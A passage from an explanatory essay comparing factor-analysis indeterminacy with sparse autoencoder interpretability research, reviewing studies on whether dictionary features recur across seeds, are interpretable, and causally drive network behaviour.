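Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, explains the problem by counting dimensions. A one-factor model of four tests contains five uncorrelated variables (the factor and four error terms), and four test scores can't determine all five. The factors in a linear model can therefore fully account for the correlations or be computed from the test scores, but not both. Principal components can be computed from the scores, so they leave correlations unexplained.

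The figure $2R^2-1$ is a worst case. If two versions of the factor have unrelated $u$ parts, they correlate at $R^2$, which is 0.78 in the first example. Johnson also suggests that the minimum may often be negative in intelligence research, where many correlations lie between 0.3 and 0.6. That would follow if $R$ were in that range, but $R$ is the correlation between the factor and the best combination of all the tests, and even four tests with loadings of 0.5 give an $R$ of 0.76. The problem is serious for short tests with weak items and fairly mild for a long intelligence test.

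### What the indeterminacy means

Steiger (1979), in *Factor Indeterminacy in the 1930’s and the 1970’s Some Interesting Parallels*, recounts that psychometricians argued about factor score indeterminacy in the late 1920s and early 1930s, lost track of it as factor analysis became popular, and had much the same argument again in the 1970s. Waller (2023), in *Breaking Our Silence on Factor Score Indeterminacy*, complains that few textbooks mention it even now. But the factor analysis function in psych, a widely used statistics package, now reports an estimate of the indeterminacy by default, according to the Personality Project's documentation.

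The psychometrician Peter Schönemann helped revive the argument. In 1972 he and Wang extended Guttman's result to sets of correlated factors and used real data to examine how much it matters in practice. In 1976 he and Steiger described an alternative that replaces factors with components. Steiger argues that researchers lose nothing by switching, because all they ever know about a factor is $\hat\eta$, which is itself a component.

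One reply is that adding more tests solves the problem. With loadings of 0.5, 57 tests are enough to raise the lowest correlation to 0.90, and it approaches one as the number of tests grows without limit. The psychometrician Stanley Mulaik defended factors this way, appealing to an infinite domain of tests, like McDonald's, in which the factors stay the same. Steiger objects that the appeal to such domains is circular, and that indeterminacy disappears only in a "factor analytic never-never land".

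This objection is a good one, because the existing tests don't determine which tests to add. Suppose one psychologist extends a four-test battery with tests that depend on $\eta$, and another extends it with tests that depend on $\eta^*$. Each finds that a single factor fits the longer battery, and each determines that factor more and more precisely, but the two factors may correlate at only 0.57. The psychologists would discover the disagreement only by giving all the tests to the same people.

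Another reply is that there is one real factor, and the indeterminacy is ordinary uncertainty about where each person stands on it given their test scores. I see no mathematical objection to this reply, but it depends on realism. We can make a valid $\eta^*$ by adding suitably scaled dice throws to everyone's factor scores. A realist can dismiss this version because dice thrown after the test didn't cause anyone's answers. Someone who thinks a factor is just whatever satisfies the model's equations has no such reason to dismiss it, so for them "the factor" doesn't refer to any one variable.

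### Five factors or six types?

The correlations also don't show whether people differ by degree or in kind. A latent profile model explains test scores by sorting people into types, with the scores uncorrelated within each type. Borsboom and colleagues cite the statistician David Bartholomew's result that a model with $p$ types can imply the same means, variances and covariances as a model with $p-1$ continuous factors. These statistics therefore can't distinguish the Big Five personality factors from six personality types.

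The simplest case has two types and one factor. Let half of the population belong to type A, whose members score $\lambda_i$ above average on test $i$, and let the other half belong to type B, whose members score $\lambda_i$ below average. The covariance between tests $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\tfrac12\lambda_i\lambda_j + \tfrac12(-\lambda_i)(-\lambda_j) = \lambda_i\lambda_j ,$$

exactly as in the one-factor model. With more types, the same thing happens in more dimensions. The averages of three types form a triangle, which lies in a plane and so matches two factors, and the averages of six types span five dimensions.

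Unlike rotation of normally distributed factors, this ambiguity may disappear when researchers look beyond the correlations. With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average of the four tests would have two clear peaks in the population with two types, but only one peak if the factor and the errors were normally distributed. But a continuous factor can have two peaks as well, so the shape of the distribution can rule out particular versions of each model without settling whether people come in types. Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a good fit doesn't establish the form of a latent variable even if we take its existence for granted. (The equivalence between factor models and networks of symptoms makes the existence doubtful too.)

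### Simple structure and independent sources

To get a unique answer, researchers have to assume more than the factor model does. Thurstone assumed simple structure, meaning that each test depends on only a few factors, so many loadings are zero. In the example with verbal and spatial tests, the original solution has simple structure, but the solution with a general factor doesn't. Varimax, a method from 1958, looks for solutions with simple structure by making the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. The squared loadings are 0.64 and zero before the 45-degree turn and all 0.32 after it, so Varimax selects the separate verbal and spatial factors.

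Steiger observes that the popularity of such methods distracted people from asking why they should expect simple structure. Suppose that good health improves all six scores, while some hormone improves the spatial scores and lowers the verbal ones. The general and contrast factors would then be the real causes, and Varimax would replace them with two neater factors that don't exist. The loadings also depend on how psychologists choose their tests. If they discard every test that mixes verbal and spatial material, simple structure may reflect little more than that choice.

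Moran and Aragam describe several stricter versions of the assumption. Bing and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under some further conditions, the loadings are identifiable if each factor has at least two "pure" indicators that depend on no other factor. Researchers don't need to know in advance which indicators these are. An older approach lets the first test depend only on the first factor, the second test only on the first two factors, and so on. This also prevents rotation, but it gives special importance to whichever tests come first.

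Independent component analysis (ICA) makes assumptions about the factors instead of the loadings. It assumes that the factors are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated, and that they aren't normally distributed. For example, suppose two independent factors are each either 1 or −1 with equal probability. On a graph with one factor on each axis, people fall on the four corners of a square. If the axes are turned 45 degrees, the corners lie on the new axes, at $(\pm\sqrt2, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt2)$. The new factors are still uncorrelated, but they aren't independent, because anyone with a nonzero value on one must have zero on the other. So only the original axes give independent factors. Two independent normal factors with equal variances form a round cloud, which looks the same however the axes are turned.

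The standard theorem covers data of the form $x = Bz$, with no error terms. If the components of $z$ are independent and non-normal, the data determine the matrix $B$ up to the order and scale of its columns. If two or more components are normal, the solution is ambiguous again. For mental abilities, the assumption of independence is a bigger obstacle than non-normality, because the positive manifold suggests that abilities correlate.

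In 2023, Rohe and Zeng linked ICA to Varimax. They proved that principal component analysis followed by Varimax recovers the true factors if the factors have a particular kind of heavy-tailed distribution, with more extreme values than a normal distribution. Psychologists had used Varimax for 65 years to simplify their loadings, but the best justification for it is based on how the factors are distributed across people.

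### Sparse scores

An SAE also relies on sparsity, but like other dictionary learning methods, it makes the scores sparse, whereas simple structure makes the loadings sparse. An active feature can still change every coordinate of the activation vector. A typology is the extreme case of sparse scores, because exactly one type applies to each person.

Sparse scores can remove ambiguity that could not otherwise be resolved, as in the earlier example of three features in a plane. Their directions are 120 degrees apart and add up to zero, so if A and B have value 1 and C is off, the activation vector is the same as if A, B and C had values 2, 2 and 1, or 3, 3 and 2, and so on. The sparse solution is the one with C off. But if the network had really set the features to 2, 2 and 1, a method that chooses the sparsest solution would still report 1, 1 and 0. And if features could take negative values,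 the sparsest solution would be C alone at −1, since the directions of A and B add up to the opposite of C's.

Sparsity gives the right answer only if the true features are sparse enough and their directions don't allow a different sparse solution. These conditions apply when the directions are known. An SAE has to learn the directions too, so it needs further assumptions. Dorrell (2026) reviews the theorems in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* and notes that most of them assume a particular process generated the data, then show when the method recovers the features in that process. For SAEs, a 2026 result by Cui and colleagues requires extreme sparsity and feature directions no two of which have a positive inner product.

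Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, combine two kinds of theorem into a more ambitious argument. They assume that latent variables in the world, such as whether a picture contains an elephant, generate the network's inputs. Identifiability theory shows that a network trained to classify these inputs represents the variables up to a linear map. If the variables are sparse, sparse coding can then recover them up to their order. The argument requires that the network's activations preserve all the information in the variables, that every variable matters for the task, and that training finds the best possible solution. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that assuming such variables generated the data is controversial, and they offer an alternative version in which features are merely properties extracted from the data. The activations must still preserve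 all the information in those features.

These theorems apply when a network's features meet the assumptions. Dorrell studies what dictionary learning produces whether or not they do, and proves that at an optimum no feature is active only when another feature is active. This condition rules out hierarchies, though independent sparse features can satisfy it. Suppose that a network has one direction for text in base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits, and a perpendicular direction that it adds when the base64 text consists of digits. A dictionary that copies these directions represents a digit string with two active features of value 1, for a total activation of 2. Another dictionary could have one entry for base64 letters and one for base64 digits, with the digit entry pointing halfway between the network's two directions. It represents the same string with one active feature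 of value $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty on total activation favours the one with separate entries for letters and digits.

Finding separate SAE features for base64 letters and base64 digits is therefore no evidence that the network lacks a general feature for base64. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the preference comes from the penalty itself, and Dorrell's analysis already sets aside the limits of particular encoders. So even if every SAE trained on a network found the same dictionary, which real SAEs don't, the agreement might show only that they share an assumption. Simple structure has the same weakness, since Varimax would give every psychologist the same wrong answer in the hormone example.

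### What a realist can keep

Some philosophers think this kind of underdetermination counts against realism. John Norton argues that if two theories share a core that accounts for all the observations, whatever they add to the core probably represents nothing physical. For factors, the core would be the factor score $\hat\eta$, and $u$ would be a fiction.

Johnson replies that the factor model doesn't work without $u$. In the example with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two tests correlate at −0.59 among people with the same factor score, because anyone who did better on one test must have done worse on at least one other to get the same weighted sum. The correlation is zero only among people with the same value of the full factor, including $u$. If the tests have a common cause, $u$ is the part of that cause that the test scores can't determine.

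Johnson sees factor analysis as inference to the best explanation. On this view, researchers who care only about prediction can stop at $\hat\eta$, while others posit $\eta$ to explain the correlations, even though it doesn't improve prediction. This seems to defend realism against the charge that indeterminacy makes factors meaningless, but it doesn't show that any given factor exists. A common cause is the best explanation only if it is better than alternatives such as overlapping processes or mutual influence.

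A realist can also point out that the indeterminacy leaves much of the model fixed. All the versions of a factor that fit with given loadings imply the same dependence of each test on the factor and the same correlations throughout the model. They differ in how much of the factor each person has and how it is distributed. In one of Johnson's examples, one version of an ability is spread symmetrically across the population, while another includes a small group of exceptionally able people, and the test scores are identical. New tests may help, but they can also change which factor is being measured. If a researcher adds a navigation task to four tests of mentally rotating objects, the new factor may be the old ability measured better or a broader spatial ability. Johnson suspects there may be no fact of the matter about which it is.

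For individual scores, Johnson recommends admitting more uncertainty than psychologists usually do. If everything is normally distributed, someone with a factor score of zero on the four tests has a 95% chance of being within 0.91 of zero on the factor. Without an assumption about the shape of $u$, we have only Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees that at least 95% of people are within 2.08 of their factor scores. For someone with a score of zero, that range would include about 96% of a normally distributed population.

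## Do dictionary methods find features that the network itself has?

According to the theorems on dictionary learning, an SAE recovers a network's features if the network meets certain assumptions. Nobody knows whether trained language models meet them, so researchers have tested the dictionaries directly. Their tests bear on three different claims about a feature:

- It recurs: another SAE trained on the same network also finds it.
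- It is interpretable: a person or a language model can describe when it is active.
- The network uses it: later computations depend on it.

People often run these claims together, but evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

### Training the same SAE twice

A number called the random seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. If the data single out one dictionary, SAEs trained with different seeds should learn the same one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and processed the same text in the same order, so only the seed differed.

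Dictionary entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them using an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For the larger model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries per dictionary, the figure was 30%.

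The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. In a space of 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. But 0.7 is a lenient standard for calling two features the same, because it allows them to be up to 46 degrees apart.

Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from more random seeds only slowly reduces the share of features without a match. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training.

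The amount of training text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare SAEs trained on small samples of activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one common type of SAE, the share of matched features rose from 2% with 5 million activations to 29% with 50 million, although the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Even these shares may be too high, because the SAEs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the paper's three examples of matched pairs, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

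### Unstable features in a recurring subspace

Comparing two SAEs can show how many features match, but not whether a particular feature recurs in nearly every SAE or matched once by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on the activations after layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder vectors had a similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder vector. The average recurrence rate across features was about 0.75.

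This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two studies used different networks, and Gerasimov and colleagues didn't require the encoder vectors to match. The rate also varied widely between features. About half of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8 to 10% recurred in at most 5% of them (the paper's tables give slightly different figures for the same setting).

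The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and automatic descriptions of them mostly concerned spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4%, compared with 32% for stable features. With more training, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data.

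The unstable features span a subspace that recurs across SAEs, even though the individual features don't. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE and showed that these dimensions also account for most of the unstable features in other SAEs. This resembles the rotation problem in factor analysis, but it affects only part of the space.

For example, suppose that a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle in some plane. An SAE can rebuild every point on the circle from three directions 120 degrees apart, with at most two active at once. It can do so equally well if we turn all three directions by 60 degrees. If all times are equally common, the sparsity penalty is the same too. But the nearest directions in the two dictionaries have a similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual rule none of the three features recurs. In symbols,

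$$h = Az + Bw = Az + (RB)\,w' ,$$

where the columns of $B$ are the three directions in the plane, $R$ turns the plane, and $w'$ contains the new activations. The features in $A$, which represent everything else, stay the same. In the ordinary factor model we can rotate all the factors together, whereas here sparsity fixes some of the features and leaves others free to turn within their own subspace.

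To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional artificial activations from 100 known features. They put 20 of the features in a single plane and let the other 80 point in any direction. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

Rotation can produce instability, but it is probably not the whole explanation, even in this example. With four evenly spaced directions in a plane, every direction in the plane has a match above 0.7. If the SAEs had spread 20 features around the plane, nearly all of them should have recurred, so many of the learned directions probably pointed partly out of it. The recurring subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By a measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number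 of stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature arises from rotation.

### Larger dictionaries

Researchers also have to choose the size of the dictionary, and nobody knows how many features a network has. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs of different sizes converge on a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of indivisible parts. They compared eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

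Researchers moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstructions, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new in this sense, including one for the phrase "make sure". Features with a higher similarity mostly duplicated information the smaller dictionary already had.

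Some of these duplicates came from splitting, in which several narrower features replace one broad feature. Others resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, as if the larger SAE had merged them. Leask and colleagues illustrate merging with the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every combination, and a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs only one active entry, so a sparsity penalty favours it even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

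Researchers looked for merged features in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 entries. The second had 2,304, about four of which were active for each vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time.

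This shows that the features have interpretable components, but it doesn't show that the network builds "Einstein" out of them. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so the listed components leave much of a typical feature unexplained. A network might also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction partly overlaps with those for related concepts.

Splitting also has a less visible form called feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a dictionary with one feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". The general feature may stay off when the word is "lion", because the SAE is trained to keep few features active. The SAE then appears to have a feature for words that start with L, but that feature has exceptions that its description doesn't mention.

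Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report a similar case in a model that turns texts into vectors for search. In a dictionary of 512 entries, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of the examples starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 entries, the corresponding feature was active on only 24% of them, and a separate feature for "ab" covered most of the rest.

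Even so, Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a single underlying set of features. In their theory, a small dictionary with the right sparsity recovers the most common features, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on two such embedding models. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. SAEs with 16,384 entries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. The principal components of those collections shared almost none in most cases. The feature for the prefix "a" also recovered in the largest dictionaries.

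These results are good evidence against the view that larger dictionaries keep cutting features into smaller pieces, but weaker evidence that the largest dictionaries are right. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, and the comparison doesn't test the other 98%.

When Peng and colleagues allowed smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the "a" feature no longer disappeared temporarily. This suggests that some splitting results from allowing too few active features. The colour example fits this explanation, since merging "blue" and "square" has no advantage if an SAE can use two features without extra penalty. But the researcher then has to know how many features the network has active on a typical input, which is as hard to find out as how large the dictionary should be.

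### Interpretable features in random networks

There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers usually have a language model describe each feature from examples of text that activate it. The same model or another one then uses the description to predict when the feature is active on new text. A high score means that the description is accurate, but the feature may still not recur across seeds. For example, one feature that Paulo and Belrose found with only one of two seeds was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, but its best match in the other dictionary had an average similarity of only 0.10.

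More basically, an accurate description might not reflect anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. Each dictionary had 64 times as many entries as the activation vector had coordinates. The interpretability scores of the trained and random networks overlapped for the largest model, but the random networks scored lower for the smallest ones.

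The random networks resemble Wood's coin tosses, which fitted the Rasch model although there was no coin-tossing ability. In both cases, a researcher gets a satisfactory result without the thing they were looking for. But the random networks aren't pure noise. A random network still turns each word into its own distinctive vector, so a feature for one particular word correctly describes its activations. Heap and colleagues also ran a control much more like coin tossing, in which they replaced a word's usual vector with fresh random numbers at each occurrence. The interpretability scores then fell almost to chance. The scores can therefore show that the activations have some structure, but they don't show whether that structure comes from training or was already in the text.

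The scores did not reflect some differences between the trained and random networks. Features in later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties, while features in the random networks remained tied to one word or a few. Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, though many still got high interpretability scores.

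### Are the quality measures any good?

Most comparisons between SAEs rely on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests much as a psychometrician would check a questionnaire. A good test should give the same SAE about the same score each time, give better scores as the SAE trains, and agree with the truth where it is known.

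Two of the measures did badly. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether removing the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, harms a probe for that category more than probes for others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers remove the features linked to gender. When researchers removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that untrained SAEs are better.

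Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with 4,096 entries, on artificial activations made from 16,384 features, so the true features were known. At its usual setting, targeted probe perturbation gave scores that were unrelated to how closely an SAE's learned directions matched the true ones (rank correlation −0.03). Spurious correlation removal did better at its usual setting, with a correlation of 0.65, but it still scored a perfect dictionary lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 features removed, its correlation was −0.64.

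The most reliable measures were versions of sparse probing, which tests whether a probe can detect a property from just a few dictionary features. But even these provide little evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own directions, because it can make a property easy to detect without containing the network's direction for it. With 16 features per probe, probes on almost every SAE detected individual true features with more than 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

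The audit is also relevant to claims that one type of SAE is better than another. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each, and on many of the measures a different variant scored best with each seed. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which dictionaries of random features matched trained SAEs on interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing.

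### Attempts to make dictionaries repeatable

One response is to redesign the SAE so that its solution is closer to unique. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE identifiable if separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and the same activations, up to order and sign. They prove that stable directions aren't enough, because with some dictionaries two encoders can represent the same input with different sets of active features. Their design allows negative activations, penalises overlap between directions that are likely to be active together, and replaces the standard SAE's one-step encoder with one that updates the activations over several steps.

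They tested the changes cumulatively on artificial data with 4,096 known features and on Pythia-160M, using dictionaries of 4,096 entries. The table shows the average similarity between the directions from different seeds, and the average overlap between the sets of active features, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| SAE | Directions, artificial data | Active features, artificial data | Directions, Pythia-160M | Active features, Pythia-160M |
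|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With overlap penalty too | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With multi-step encoder too | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data the complete design is almost perfectly repeatable. On Pythia-160M it is slightly less repeatable than the standard SAE, even though it reconstructs the activations best. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower repeatability to the difficulty of finding the best solution in training. Alternatively, Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which case better optimisation wouldn't help.

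A simpler change is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, did this for SAEs on Pythia-70M. Under a strict matching rule like Paulo and Belrose's, the share of features still in use that were found with all three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also disabled about 90% of the dictionary. In one setting, only 1,699 of 16,384 features remained in use, and 35% of these is about 600, compared with at most about 330 shared features before. The number of shared features therefore roughly doubled, which is much less than the seventeenfold rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't test whether an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 entries would do as well.

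Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This helps anyone who needs to find the same features each time they train a dictionary. But the stability is weaker evidence about the network itself, because the researchers selected features that recurred, much as psychologists can get simple structure by selecting their tests.

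All of these methods still assume that features are sparse. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) instead used ICA, which relies on features being far from normally distributed. Using a million activations per layer from GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, they found many directions that closely match SAE features and some that no single SAE feature captures well.

Agreement between methods with different assumptions is better evidence than agreement between two SAEs. But the assumptions of SAEs and ICA overlap, since a rarely active feature is also far from normally distributed. ICA also can't recover a full set of features in superposition, because it finds at most as many components as the activation vector has dimensions.

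The remaining response is to stop expecting a unique set of directions. Bhalla and colleagues argued in 2026 that some concepts have several dimensions and that an SAE can represent them with several equally valid sets of features. Days of the week may be an example. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues in which a group of GPT-2's dictionary features together arrange the weekday names in a cycle. If the network represents the week as a circle, researchers should report the circle and the plane it lies in, since it makes little sense to ask which directions in that plane are the true ones. This would explain some of the instability without giving up the idea that the network has features, but it can't justify claiming that a particular unstable direction is one of them.

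### From recurring to being used

Recurring features do seem to matter more to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with an SAE's reconstructions after removing some of the features. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the stable features still harmed GPT-2's next-word predictions far more.

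Later layers therefore depend on the information that stable features carry. But SAEs are trained to capture whatever accounts for most of the variation in the activations, so features that do this are likely to appear with every seed. Removing a large part of the activations would harm the predictions even if the network didn't use that part as a unit.

Peng and colleagues analysed the embedding models' final output vectors. No later layer reads these vectors, so the features can recur in every dictionary without the model itself making any further use of them.

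## Does a feature direction cause what the network does, or sum it up?

Considered as a score, a feature's activation is a composite of the activation vector's coordinates, like a principal component, so it can't explain those coordinates. But when researchers say that a language model declined a request because its refusal feature was active, they usually mean that earlier layers wrote along the feature's direction, and that later layers read it and produced the refusal. The encoder equation is no evidence for this causal hypothesis.

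A composite can still be a cause if its effect depends on the total and not on how the total is made up. A loaded lorry's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, and it makes a bridge sag equally whether the load is bricks or an equal weight of flour. Socioeconomic status failed this test in the earlier example, because houses responded mostly to income and books mostly to education. Researchers can check whether a weighted sum of coordinates causes an output by raising the sum by the same amount through different coordinates and seeing whether the output changes in the same way.

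The answer can depend on which part of the network reads the feature. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, studied a network that summarises each event in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, as a vector of 256 numbers. One component, or head, reads this vector to predict the direction the neutrino came from. An SAE found a feature for bright events with little noise, but removing it changed the head's average error by only 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features. (Replacing the whole vector with its average shifted the predictions by 56 degrees.)

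The researchers then trained another head to predict how large the direction error would be. Removing the same feature raised the errors this head predicted by roughly a third, and the contrast between the two heads held for all four dictionaries the researchers trained. So the feature is a cause of what the new head does, although it is only an unused summary for the first head.

### Reading directions and writing directions

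A dictionary feature's decoder vector corresponds to the loadings in factor analysis, and its encoder weights correspond to the scoring weights psychologists use to estimate a factor. A probe has only scoring weights, which are easy to mistake for the direction in which the network stores the property. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues explained the same mistake in brain imaging, where researchers had been reading a classifier's weights as a map of the underlying brain activity.

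For example, suppose that one coordinate of the activation vector is a text's sentiment plus its length, and another is just its length:

$$h_1 = s + n, \qquad h_2 = n .$$

The best probe for sentiment is $h_1 - h_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second coordinate seems to matter as much as the first, although it has nothing to do with sentiment. The network writes sentiment along (1, 0). If researchers steer by adding the probe's weights (1, −1) to the vector, sentiment rises by two units and length falls by one. Later layers would process the text as if it were more positive and shorter.

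Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the probe's weights by the covariance matrix of the activations. If $s$ and $n$ are uncorrelated and have variance one, this gives (1, 0). The same step turns the scoring weights of the four tests in the earlier example back into numbers proportional to their loadings. When a property is either present or absent, a simpler way to get the same direction is to average the activation vectors with the property and subtract the average of those without it.

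Neither method separates properties that occur together. If positive texts also tend to be longer, so that $n$ is half a unit higher for each unit of $s$, both methods give the direction (1.5, 0.5), and steering along it again changes the length.

### How each kind of experiment can mislead

A probe can succeed even on activations that have no causal connection to the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses.

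In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give a minimal example in which two coordinates are always equal and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but changing that coordinate doesn't affect the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ. Guo, Li and Chen also prove a more general result. If an edit moves activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign, unless we make further assumptions about how the network responds.

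Ablation shows whether removing part of a network changes its output, but the size of the change can overstate or understate that part's importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which later parts of a network partly made up for components that researchers had disabled, so those components looked less important than they are. The opposite error occurs in experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts their singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover, so the sudden effect came largely from disturbing other regions.

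One feature in the neutrino network tracks brightness. Setting it to zero increased the direction error by 15 degrees on bright events, but raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the direction head needs the feature to stay near its usual level and doesn't treat a higher value as more brightness. For the head that predicts errors, the effect went steadily in one direction as the feature rose, as expected if that head uses the feature as a quantity. An experiment that only removed the feature would have missed this difference and suggested that the direction head uses brightness.

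Steering shows that a push in some direction is enough to change behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally comes about that way. A sedative, for example, will stop people shouting, whatever made them shout. Strong steering can also push activations far outside their usual range. When Guo and colleagues pushed features by as much as their largest observed activation, the effect nearly always had the same sign as that of a tiny push. At five times that strength, the effect per unit of push differed from that of a tiny push by more than half for most features.

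### Do good scores predict good interventions?

Researchers often find features by their correlation with a behaviour, then use them to change that behaviour. Guo and colleagues tested this practice on four language models with eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital or continuing a pattern. For each feature, they compared the effect of intervening on it with the effect a linear probe implied. They also calculated gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation.

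For features chosen by a statistical discovery method, the gradients typically gave an effect only 3 to 5% as large as the probe implied. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the gradients correctly predicted whether the probability of the right answer would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. They read only the last position of each prompt, so they missed many features that are active only at earlier positions. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects.

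An SAE's interpretability is also a poor guide to how well its features steer a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with how well their features steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation disappeared when they looked only at features that strongly changed the model's next-word predictions.

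They scored steering with AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges whether the steered text expresses the intended concept, follows the instruction and is fluent. Wu and colleagues, who built AxBench, reported in 2025 that prompting a model worked better than steering it with SAE features. Arad and colleagues found that SAE steering works well if researchers choose features by their effects on the output, and Wang, Hu and colleagues improved on that selection method by about 53% on average. These comparisons are useful to anyone who wants to control a model, but they provide little evidence about whether features are causes. A prompt can change thousands of features at once, so we should expect it to work better than steering along one direction, even if that direction has a real effect.

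### Removing the same feature twice

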